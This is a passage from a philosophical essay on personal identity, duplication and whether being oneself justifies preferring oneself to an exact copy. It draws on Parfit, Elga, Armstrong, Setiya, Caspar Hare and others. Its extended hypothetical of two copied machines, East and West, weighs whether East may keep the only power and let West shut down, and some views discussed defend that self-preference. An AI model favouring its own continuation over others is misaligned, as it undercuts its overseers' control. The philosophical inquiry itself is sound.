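According to Parfit, Bernard Williams thought that whether a future person is you must depend only on the relation between the two of you, not on what happens to anyone else. Suppose a single Replica of you wakes up on Mars. If being you required only R and uniqueness, he would be you, but he would stop being you as soon as scientists on a moon of Jupiter made another Replica. Williams concluded that even a single Replica would not be you, and that survival requires a continuous body.

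Parfit answers that brains can branch too. Suppose half your brain is already in your brother's body when a surgeon in another wing of the hospital accidentally destroys the other half. It would be just as strange if your survival depended on that accident. He agrees with Williams that what matters shouldn't depend on events elsewhere, but he thinks R satisfies this requirement and identity doesn't.

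Parfit reports that Thomas Nagel held that a person essentially is a particular brain. Nagel also described people who every year enter a machine that destroys them and builds a Replica with the body of a thirty-year-old. He called such a being a "series-person", which lives on through a succession of brains, and granted that it could use the machine rationally. Parfit replies that if Nagel is right, each of us shares a body with a series-person, and says that "I" in the rest of his book refers to the series-person. This reply is ingenious, but redefining "I" will probably not reassure someone who is afraid of the machine.

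David Lewis tried to preserve the view that identity is what matters in survival, without requiring a continuous brain. As Sider (2018) explains in *Asymmetric personal identity*, Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Nobody goes out of existence when they separate. Sider prefers to say that a person is a momentary stage, and that "I will wake up in a red room" is true if a suitable later stage wakes up in one. If one successor wakes up in a red room and the other in a blue one, both predictions are true. But Sider points out that someone who had been through many divisions, and remembered waking up in a room of each colour about half the time, could reasonably be 50% confident of red. His theory seems to imply that she should be certain of both. He suggests that explaining her uncertainty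 requires recognising a special kind of first-person thought about the future.

Sider and Parfit both hold that someone about to divide has a stake in both successors, but they disagree about whether to call that stake identity.

Gustafsson challenges Parfit more directly in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (Australasian Journal of Philosophy, 2021), starting from Parfit's own example of a sleeping pill. Suppose you have taken the pill and are in the half-hour that it will make you forget. Suppose also that only memories count as psychological connections, and that the chain of connections must run forwards in time. Then nothing connects you to the person who wakes up tomorrow, so learning that you had swallowed a fatal poison should be no worse news than learning that it was the sleeping pill, which is absurd.

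Gustafsson considers two ways to avoid this. One is to let the chain run back to the time before the forgotten half-hour and then forward to tomorrow. Parfit wants the dying traveller to think about his Replica in the same way. But the same kind of chain, back to the original person and forward again, links the two people who wake up after a division, whom Gustafsson calls Lefty and Righty. Lefty would then have a reason to care about Righty's old age as he cares about his own, and it seems clear that he has no such reason.

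The other is to count shared beliefs and desires as connections, since a sleeping pill doesn't remove those. But suppose Lefty publishes a philosophical paper that persuades Righty to adopt many of Lefty's most fundamental beliefs. Righty's beliefs would then depend on Lefty's, but Lefty wouldn't survive as Righty just by persuading him. To exclude cases like this, Gustafsson thinks we have to require that the connections arise in something like the normal way, through the continued existence of the same brain. Neither teletransportation nor uploading your mind to a computer would then preserve what matters, even if the uploaded mind were conscious. Gustafsson himself thinks that what matters is the continuity of experience itself.

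This is a serious problem for Parfit's claim that R may have any cause. But a requirement between "any cause" and "the same brain" seems possible. For example, a later mind might have to get its whole psychology directly from the earlier one. That would rule out the philosophical paper and allow the Scanner. Defenders of this requirement would have to explain why this sort of cause matters, but Gustafsson says that anyone who insists on the normal cause must give a similar explanation.

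### One stream of experience or two

Two copies with the same program and the same inputs would have the same experiences as long as nothing interfered. It is not obvious whether there would be twice as much experience as with one copy.

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines learning that everyone lives in a simulation and that 100 perfectly synchronised copies of it are running. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or accept a 99% chance of losing all 100 for a 1% chance of saving them all. Both options save one copy on average, so a utilitarian who values each individual separately and then adds up the values should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much.

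Some of the preference for the first option may have another source. A commenter points out that any particular copy has a 1% chance of surviving either way, so somebody who cared only about the copy they were in would have no reason to prefer that option. Another commenter imagines that someone richer is running 50 more copies that are certain to continue, and finds indifference more reasonable in that case. This fits Dai's idea that the important thing is for at least one copy to continue.

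Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* that two brains in the same state have two experiences. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, he calls it "prima facie implausible and farfetched" that torturing someone is less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. One commenter disagrees and thinks of two synchronised copies as one individual in two places.

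At the outpost, the answer affects how much would be lost if one of two synchronised copies shut down. Nothing would be lost while their inputs were the same if their experiences count as one, but half the experience would end if they count as two. Either way, the loss would be the same whichever machine shut down, so neither answer gives either copy a reason to want to be the survivor.

### Before and after copying

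Copies with the same program and memories can still want different things, as Skalse's two copies did when each wanted resources for itself. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares selfish copies to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Their beliefs would differ if each used his country's name instead of "my country".

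Being copied can make a selfish agent disagree with its successors. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* imagines an egoist who is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to continue as both, or has no idea which one to expect to be, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2 units. But the chooser will also be an egoist and will take the 1 unit. The original therefore has a selfish reason to make itself less selfish before it is copied.

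Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- It values its own perceptions, such as its own feelings of pleasure.
- It values the welfare of one individual, whom its goal describes in detail from the start.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Humans aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains, so the second design doesn't fit them, at least at the start of life. Agents of the first and third kinds will want to change themselves, because they can foresee that their later choices will go against what they want now. An agent of the third kind would freeze its present values before observing anything else. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and try to undo it. Dai points out that someone who undid all of it would no longer be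 selfish.

### The button game

Suppose the engineers copy an egoist and give each copy a button. Pressing it gives the presser 10 units of pleasure and reduces the other copy's pleasure by 15. The table shows what one copy gets.

| | The other doesn't press | The other presses |
|---|---|---|
| **It doesn't press** | 0 | −15 |
| **It presses** | 10 | −5 |

Before the copying, the original wants neither copy to press. If neither presses, each gets 0; if both press, each gets −5; and if only one presses, that copy gains less than the other loses. After the copying, each copy sees that pressing makes it 10 units better off whatever the other does, so both press and end up worse off than if neither had. Although they were one agent an hour earlier, they are in the same position as the two egoists who kept their painkillers.

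The original cannot rely on a resolution not to press. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless later copies forget the commitment or have different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, so the original would be safer asking the engineers to disconnect the buttons.

The copies may do better if they know they will decide alike. They have the same program and face the same choice, so either both will press or neither will. Each copy is then choosing between 0 if neither presses and −5 if both do, and shouldn't press.

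A causal decision theorist, who counts only what an act causes, will object that one copy's restraint doesn't stop the other from pressing, and that whatever the other does, each copy gets 10 more by pressing. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory deals with this objection through what he calls a linking, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. If both copies believe they will decide alike, neither presses, which makes the belief true. If both believe they will decide differently, each expects 10 if it presses and −15 if it doesn't, so both press, and the belief is false.

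An agent that follows Armstrong's theory looks for self-confirming linkings, accepts one with any agent that would do the same, and then does whatever is best given the linking. The agents need not be exact copies. Armstrong does not claim that this is the ideal theory of rational choice, only that agents who follow it can make certain gains. He also leaves aside linkings that are merely likely, which would be common once copies had begun to diverge. As a rough calculation for such cases, if a copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability *q*, it expects 10 − 15*q* from pressing and 15*q* − 15 from not pressing, so it should refrain from pressing only if *q* is more than 5/6.

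Now suppose that only one copy has a button. If it presses, it gains 10 units and the other copy loses 15. The other copy has nothing to decide, so the first copy's choice isn't linked to any other decision. The first copy may know that the other would do the same in its place, but the other has no button and can't hurt it, so a selfish copy presses. Before the copying, the original would have objected, because with an even chance of being either copy it would expect to lose 2.5 units.

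An agent could avoid this by always following the policy it would have chosen before it knew which copy it would be. Armstrong presents his theory as a version of the more general updateless decision theory, which works this way. But the copy would leave the button alone only if it took account of a loss that it knows will fall on somebody else, and an agent that cares only about its own future will not do that.

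Copies with a shared goal don't need any of this. If both want as much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it, neither would press the button, even if it had the only one, because pressing it destroys 5 units of pleasure.

Even when copies share goals, some questions about them are hard. Armstrong imagines someone tossing a fair coin and creating one agent if it lands heads and two copies if it lands tails. Each agent can pay *x* pounds for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If the agents put all their money towards a common cause, they gain 1 − *x* twice after tails and lose *x* once after heads, so they should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. If they instead care about the average welfare of the copies, they should pay only up to half a pound. The agents know the same things about the coin in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how they value one another.

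### Not knowing which one you are

Each copy in the button game can at least work out which act would benefit itself, but Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes someone who can't.

Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force writes that it has created a duplicate of him in a perfect replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same letter. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Dr Evil knows that the Force never lies.

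He wants to look after himself, but that goal alone doesn't determine what he should do. If he is the man on the moon, he is safe and can carry on with his plan. If he is the duplicate, he has to surrender. His choice depends on how confident he is that he is the duplicate. Suppose that destroying the Earth is worth 20 to him, torture −100 and surrender 0.

| | He is Dr Evil | He is the duplicate |
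|---|---|---|
| **He surrenders** | 0 | 0 |
| **He holds out** | 20 | −100 |

If he is certain that he is Dr Evil, he should hold out. If he thinks the probability is one half, holding out is worth −40 on average, so he should surrender.

Elga argues for a probability of one half. He holds that if you know that several people in your world, including you, are in states that can't be told apart from the inside, you should be equally confident of being each of them. This principle applies only when you believe that the duplicates really exist, so it doesn't require you to take every brain-in-a-vat story seriously.

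The obvious objection is that Dr Evil remembers growing up as Dr Evil and should trust his memory. Elga replies with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he is asleep, then toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. If the person who wakes trusts his memory of being Al, he will conclude that the coin landed heads. But whoever wakes up will have that memory, so this reasoning will be wrong nine times out of ten. Elga concludes that he should still give heads a probability of 10%.

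The equal division follows from a version in which both men wake up. The coin may have landed heads or tails, and the person wondering may be Al or the duplicate, so there are four possibilities. The toss had nothing to do with who he is, so if he learned that he was Al, he should still think tails nine times as likely as heads. Elga argues from the previous case that he should think the same if he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. So "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are each nine times as likely as "heads and Al", which makes them equally likely. Each gets 45%, and the two heads possibilities get 5% each.

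Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, accepts the symmetry between Dr Evil and his duplicate but denies that Dr Evil must therefore assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate. Weatherson distinguishes risk, as when someone bets on a fair roulette wheel, from uncertainty, as when someone wonders whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Under uncertainty we have no good grounds for an exact probability, so he uses a range of probabilities instead. Dr Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range from 0.4 to 0.6, or even from 0 to 1.

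Weatherson also thinks that Al's confidence in heads need not stay at 10% when he wakes up. Suppose Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back, and Jane then hears that Mack has won. Jane now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Because she knows nothing about horses, she may no longer be able to assign a probability of exactly one in six to the die having landed on 2. Al is in a similar position, because he has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. In a related criticism, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that Elga's reasoning about his last thought experiment is circular, because one step is justified only if we already accept his principle.

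Elga's principle also has trouble with infinitely many duplicates. In Weatherson's example, Dr Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and wipes their memories every fifty years. Morgan doesn't know her serial number or how many wipes there have been. If she supposes that her serial number is 57, only 58 possible numbers of wipes are no larger than that and infinitely many are larger, so she should be certain that the number of wipes is larger, and the same goes for any other serial number. But if she starts by supposing some number of wipes, the same reasoning makes her certain of the opposite, that her serial number is at least as large. Weatherson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since Elga could give up a principle of probability that most people accept.

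These objections matter less to Dr Evil's decision than to the theory of probability. On the numbers above, he should surrender if the probability that he is the duplicate is more than one in six, so he should surrender whether he puts it at a half or at a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Only a very wide range, such as 0 to 1, leaves him with no answer.

Elga is uneasy about his conclusion, because Dr Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have been fairly confident that he was one of them, and would have refused to surrender. The Force could have responded with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

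The letter would not have worked on a villain who wanted only to destroy the Earth and didn't care what happened to himself. He would hold out whether he was the original or the copy.

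## Whether being oneself is a reason to prefer oneself to an exact copy

The engineers have loaded the sand-counter's program and memories into two identical machines, East and West, at opposite ends of the outpost, and have told each which one it is. Both want there to be less pain, they would be equally good at relieving it, and their lives would go equally well. There is power for only one of them, and East controls the switch. East finds that it cares more about its own survival than about West's, and wonders whether this gives it any reason to keep the power. Any reason to preserve an existing being for its own sake also applies to West.

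### The argument from no relevant difference

The case against East can be put in two premises.

1. Difference: a preference for one being's survival over another's is justified only if the two differ in some way that bears on value.
2. Sameness: exact copies do not differ in any such way.

So East is not justified in preferring itself, and neither is West.

The two machines do differ in small ways. East is nearer the beach, and only East believes that it is at the east end, but neither fact makes its life more worth saving. Each machine also has the property of being itself, which the other lacks, but nothing suggests that being East is worth more than being West. To East, it seems much more important that only one of the machines is "me". But if someone else wrote a complete description of both machines, neither would have the label "me", and if West wrote one, the label would be on West.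 So Sameness looks true, at least if value is agent-neutral.

Difference is easier to doubt, because it assumes that a preference must rest on something about the two candidates and not on how the chooser is related to them. The mother on the beach in Howard's example seems to have a special reason to save her own child, even if she doesn't think the other child's life is worth less. Similarly, McDaniel's *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2012) suggests that people may have a basic duty to care for themselves, alongside their duty to bring about the best outcome. If so, it could be permissible to favour oneself even when the result is no better.

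The argument therefore refutes the idea that everyone should want East to survive, but leaves open whether East has an agent-relative reason to want it. Someone who thinks East has such a reason still has to explain where it comes from. Identity alone doesn't seem a promising source, because everything is identical to itself, including each grain of sand, whereas a parent's relation to a child involves love and years of care.

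### Principles that name no one

The philosopher R. M. Hare made universalizability central to his ethics. It requires anyone who makes a moral judgement about one case to make the same judgement about every case with exactly the same general features, whoever is involved. Mackie also discussed this requirement, and took its first stage to be that merely being one person rather than another makes no moral difference.

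Universalizability allows self-preference but makes it mutual. "East should have the power because it is East" fails the test because it names an individual, but "each copy may favour itself" passes because it doesn't. If East relies on the second principle, it has to let West rely on it too, and can't complain if West reaches the switch first.

R. M. Hare also held that moral judgements are prescriptions, so that nobody can sincerely accept that a person ought to do something without wanting them to do it. This is a problem for the stronger principle that each copy *ought* to save itself, because East would have to want West to take the power while also wanting to take it itself. A principle that only permits each copy to save itself avoids the problem, because East can accept that West may try for the switch and still hope that West fails. Someone who rejects this account of moral judgement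 can keep the stronger principle as well, like the egoist who hides the painkiller while agreeing that the other patient ought to grab it.

### Required, permitted or merely not irrational

Suppose the engineers offer to toss a coin for the power. East's answer could show what it thinks about self-preference.

- If self-preference is required, East would be making a mistake by agreeing to the toss when it could simply keep the power.
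- If it is permitted, East may keep the power or agree to the toss.
- If it is merely not irrational, East has no reason to prefer itself, but doing so need not involve any confusion. Someone who always takes the left-hand one of two identical cups has a preference of this kind.

The argument from no relevant difference is strongest against the first claim. It is weak against the third, because a preference held for no reason need not involve a false belief or a contradiction. But a preference for left-hand cups harms nobody, whereas West would die if East kept the power. To justify keeping it, East needs self-preference to be at least permitted.

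In *Eliminating Prudential Reasons*, Worsnip argues that your own well-being gives you reasons beyond its moral importance only if you care about it. A father who walks through wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate may be worse off overall, and morality doesn't require the walk. It is still reasonable if he cares enough about making her happy, but he can also reasonably stay at home if he cares more about staying dry. Worsnip thinks people have the same latitude about their own well-being. If your own well-being automatically had extra weight, anyone who counted themselves equally with others would be making a mistake, which he finds implausible.

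On this view, whether East has a reason to prefer itself to an exact copy depends on what East cares about. It has one if it cares about its own life as well as about pain, but not if it cares only about pain, in which case the replaceability premise is true of it.

East always acts on its own desires, but that doesn't mean it must care about itself. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, argues that thinking it does confuses whose desire it is with what the desire is for. East's desire that there be less pain belongs to East but isn't about East. It would be satisfied if West relieved the pain after East was gone, although East wouldn't be there to *feel* satisfied.

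According to Worsnip, Parfit later held that we may give our own well-being as much weight as other people's, or more, but not less. Worsnip objects that if East may give its own life extra weight, it is hard to see why it may not give West's extra weight instead.

Worsnip also sees some appeal in the idea that people may waive their own interests but not anyone else's. If that is right, the difference between oneself and a copy can favour the copy. East could decide to give up its own life to save West's, but it would need West's consent to sacrifice West's life to save its own.

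### Setiya's argument against self-concern

Most people think they have a reason to care about themselves whether or not they do. In *Selfish Reasons*, Setiya (2015) states this view as a principle and argues that it is false. Under this principle, if something would be good for me, I have a reason to hope that it happens, and if it would be bad for me, I have a reason to hope that it doesn't. The reason comes from the effect on my well-being, not from any further result, and it depends on my thinking of the person affected as *me*.

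*Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) gives an example that shows why people believe that being oneself is a reason to prefer oneself. You and nine others take part in a trial of a diabetes drug, in which one person gets the drug and the rest get a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that whoever took the drug will very probably become paralysed. You feel sorry for that person. Then you learn that you are the one who took the drug, and your reaction is of an entirely different kind.

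As Guillot and O'Brien reconstruct it, Setiya's argument goes roughly like this:

1. I can think of myself as "I" because I know about myself in a special, immediate way. For example, I know what I believe and where my legs are without having to infer it or hear it from someone else, and I can't be mistaken about *whose* beliefs or legs they are.
2. When I can think about something because I stand in a certain relation to it, that relation has to explain why my thoughts about it matter to what I do. If I think "my glass is here", my being close to the glass explains why it makes sense for me to reach out.
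3. Knowing about someone in an immediate way is no reason to care about that person more than about others.
4. So the fact that something will happen to *me* is not in itself a reason for special concern.

Setiya considers the objection that I am also related to myself as the agent who carries out my actions. He replies that this makes me valuable to myself only as a means. I have a reason to keep myself in good condition, just as a carpenter has a reason to look after a saw, because I can't achieve anything otherwise.

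Setiya's argument is easy to apply to copies, though his paper is not mainly about them. East knows directly what it is seeing and thinking, but has to ask West what West is seeing and thinking. That would be a strange reason to think East should be the one to live. East also doesn't need itself as a means, because West would do the same work equally well.

Setiya does leave room for favouring oneself out of love. He thinks that loving someone usually involves caring about them disproportionately, and that a person's humanity is enough to justify loving them but doesn't require anyone to do so. People may therefore love themselves for the same reason they may love anyone else. If we extend this to machines worth caring about, East may love itself and keep the power. Its justification wouldn't be that it is East, though, and it may just as reasonably love West and give the power away.

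Guillot and O'Brien object that self-love doesn't explain the reaction to the drug trial. Someone who loved the other nine people as much as herself would still react differently on learning that she was the one who took the drug, and so would someone who hated herself. This seems true of human beings, but the reaction may show only how evolution has shaped us, since ancestors who dreaded their own injuries probably left more descendants. If the engineers had built East without that dread, it is not obvious what East would fail to understand.

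### The self as agent

Guillot and O'Brien accept that any special reasons to care about oneself must come from the way we relate to ourselves when we think "I". But they think Setiya takes too narrow a view of that relation. As well as knowing about myself in a special way, I affect myself in a special way, because whatever I change immediately when I act is me.

They deny that this makes me my own tool. A woman with one paralysed hand might use her healthy hand to push the paralysed fingers onto keyboard keys. She would be using the paralysed hand as a tool, but she would just be typing with the healthy one. An agent chooses the tools and sets the goals. When people decide what to do, they ask whether to type, not whether to type using themselves or someone else.

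Guillot and O'Brien next argue that nobody can value anything without also valuing whoever is doing the valuing. They say it would be absurd for an Olympic champion to treasure a gold medal while having no faith in the judges. In the same way, if I judge that something is worth pursuing, I have to take my own judgement seriously. Caring about anything therefore involves a kind of concern for myself that isn't for the sake of some further goal. I can see that everyone else has the same reason to be concerned about themselves.

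The example of the champion doesn't quite support this conclusion. She has to trust the judges' opinion, but she doesn't have to care what happens to them after the ceremony. East similarly has to trust its own judgement while deciding about the power. But it could use that judgement to decide that West should live, and after East is gone, West's judgement will be just as good as East's was.

Even if the argument succeeds, Guillot and O'Brien do not think it gives people a reason to put themselves first. They say self-concern is "non-comparative", meaning that it doesn't involve caring about one person more than another. They borrow an example from Richard Wollheim, in which I insure my house against fire and don't insure yours. It doesn't follow that I would rather your house burned down than mine. Similarly, my future matters to me in a way that yours doesn't, but I need not think it matters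 more.

In the outpost case, this suggests that East can dread its own shutdown in a way it doesn't dread West's. East can also understand that West has the same dread of its own shutdown, and can agree to the coin toss. Guillot and O'Brien's reply to Setiya therefore defends East's dread but doesn't justify East in keeping the power.

Someone might object that the reasons still add up in East's favour. Suppose East has a reason of strength 10 to save each machine, because each life is valuable, and a further reason of strength 1 to save itself. The total is then 11 for saving East and 10 for saving West. Guillot and O'Brien could answer that self-concern is part of what it is to weigh reasons at all, rather than a further reason to add to the total. That would avoid the sum, but leave it unclear what difference self-concern makes when East has to choose.

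### One special subject

Setiya and his critics assume that no subject is special in itself. Caspar Hare disagrees. He asked MIT News readers to consider that 100,000 people will have epileptic seizures tomorrow, which probably doesn't trouble them much, and then to imagine being one of those people. He thinks they would be right to find their own seizure especially important. On his view, as McDaniel describes it, my pain is worse than someone else's equally intense and long pain simply because it is mine.

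The theory behind this is Caspar Hare's egocentric presentism, which says that my experiences have a property, presence, that nobody else's have. Other people are still fully conscious. *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (Conitzer, 2020) explains this by comparison with time. Conitzer's experience of writing the paper is present in a way that his experience of going through airport security the day before is not. David's experience of eating breakfast in Australia isn't present either, even if he is eating it while Conitzer writes. Conitzer argues that philosophers who think the present moment is special in reality, and not just from our point of view, should say the same about the self.

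If East accepts egocentric presentism, it can reject Sameness. On that view, East's experiences are present and West's aren't, so it is really better for East to survive. West will say the same about itself, and East has to regard West's claim as, in Caspar Hare's phrase, "false, but rightly so", meaning that it is false but true from West's point of view.

The view is very hard to believe. Johnston (2009) jokes in his *Introduction* to Caspar Hare's book that readers are lucky, because the one special person turns out to be the author. Another problem is that East and West would disagree about which outcome is best, even though both wanted the best outcome and neither had made a mistake from its own point of view. The philosopher Berit Brogaard worries that accepting a view like this means giving up on an objective, universal morality. It would certainly mean giving up the kind of value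 that was supposed to bring agents to the same goals.

McDaniel adds that presence might come in many varieties, one for each subject, as colour comes in red, blue and green. East's experiences would then have one variety of presence and West's another, and East would have no reason to think its own was worth more.

The view may not even favour East's survival. Caspar Hare thinks presence can pass from one individual to another. He imagines dying as a happy philosopher and then finding that the present experiences are those of a battery chicken. Conitzer describes several versions of this idea, including some in which presence jumps back and forth between living people. If presence passed to West when East shut down, there would still be present experiences afterwards. East would have a reason to want this, but no obvious way to find out whether it would happen.

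### Only one subject

Zuboff, in *One Self*, argues that there is only one subject, who has every experience. He starts with two exactly similar brains at opposite ends of an operating table. One of them is yours, and a scientist stimulates both in exactly the same way. The scientist exchanges a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. Surely you stay where you are. He then exchanges the other three quarters one by one, and none of these exchanges seems to move you either. But now your whole brain is at the other end of the table. If he had swapped the whole brains at once, you would have said you had moved, although the final arrangement would be the same.

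Zuboff concludes that a single subject had a single experience in both brains, as there is a single novel in two copies of *Huckleberry Finn*. If someone burns one copy, Huck lives on in the other. Zuboff then extends this to people whose experiences differ. He says an experience is mine just because it is immediate, and all experience is immediate. He thinks my impression that I have only these experiences is an illusion. Someone with a divided brain has a similar illusion, because each of their two separate fields of awareness seems to be the whole.

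If Zuboff is right that every conscious being is the same subject, and the machines are conscious, then the same subject goes on living whoever gets the power. East therefore has nobody to prefer itself to. Zuboff's view would also give egoists a common aim, since wanting what is best for oneself would mean wanting what is best for every conscious being.

The brain exchange doesn't prove this, however. Two identical ships could trade planks one at a time until each was made entirely of the other's wood, or they could sail past each other and change places. The wood would end up in the same arrangement either way, but many people would say the ships had changed places only in the second case. The history of a brain might matter to which subject is which, just as the history of the planks matters to which ship is which.

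Zuboff also argues from probability. On the ordinary view, you would not exist if a different sperm cell had reached the egg. He puts the number of sperm cells at 200 million each time, so the odds against the right three conceptions, yours and your parents', would be about 8 × 10²⁴ to one. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence needed no luck. He compares this to finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, where it is far more likely that the coins are double-headed than that fair coins all happened to land heads.

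This argument would be powerful if we already thought Zuboff's view might be true. But someone who thinks it makes no sense for two people to be the same subject will give the view a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

The drawback of the view is that it seems to remove the difference between sacrificing someone and looking after oneself. A dentist may hurt you today to spare you worse pain next month, because you are the one who benefits. If the alien and East were the same subject, hurting the alien to spare East worse pain would apparently be just as acceptable.

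### Doing without "I"

Many philosophers think that a rational agent must be able to think of itself as "I". For example, a professor who learns that Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire won't take them off unless he realises that he is Professor So-and-so. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that agents who were closely enough connected could manage with "we" instead.

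Roelofs imagines a couple a hundred years from now, Alfie and Bettie, who have implants linking their brains. Each can move the other's body as directly as their own. They automatically share their evidence, and each can correct the other's beliefs without speaking. If Bettie concludes that they don't need bread and Alfie knows that they do, her conclusion changes at once, and Alfie's body walks to the bread aisle because it is nearer. Neither has to know which of the two they are.

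They would still have to know this if each had a special reason to promote their own well-being. Roelofs therefore adds a fourth condition, "moral unity", under which both have the same ultimate reasons. If classical utilitarianism is true, everyone already meets this condition. Otherwise, people might meet it by becoming so close that each has as much reason to help the other as to help themselves, and by agreeing to give up the protections people normally have against each other.

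If the engineers linked East and West in this way, neither would wonder whether to prefer itself. They would think "we can keep only one of our machines" and might choose the one that was easier to repair. They would reason and act perfectly well without either having special concern for itself.

A critic could say that linking the two would turn them into one agent with two bodies, so the example wouldn't show that an *agent* can do without self-concern. Roelofs agrees that they would form a group agent, but argues that the members would remain agents too. The pair might still care specially about "us" and prefer its own survival to the alien's. Roelofs doesn't defend Parfit's more radical suggestion that rational agents could do without any first-person thoughts.

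Without the link, East and West don't share evidence and can't move each other's arms. But if they want only for there to be less pain, they already have the same ultimate aims. East needs the thought "I" to know which machine's arm will move when it reaches for the switch, but not to decide which machine should have the power.
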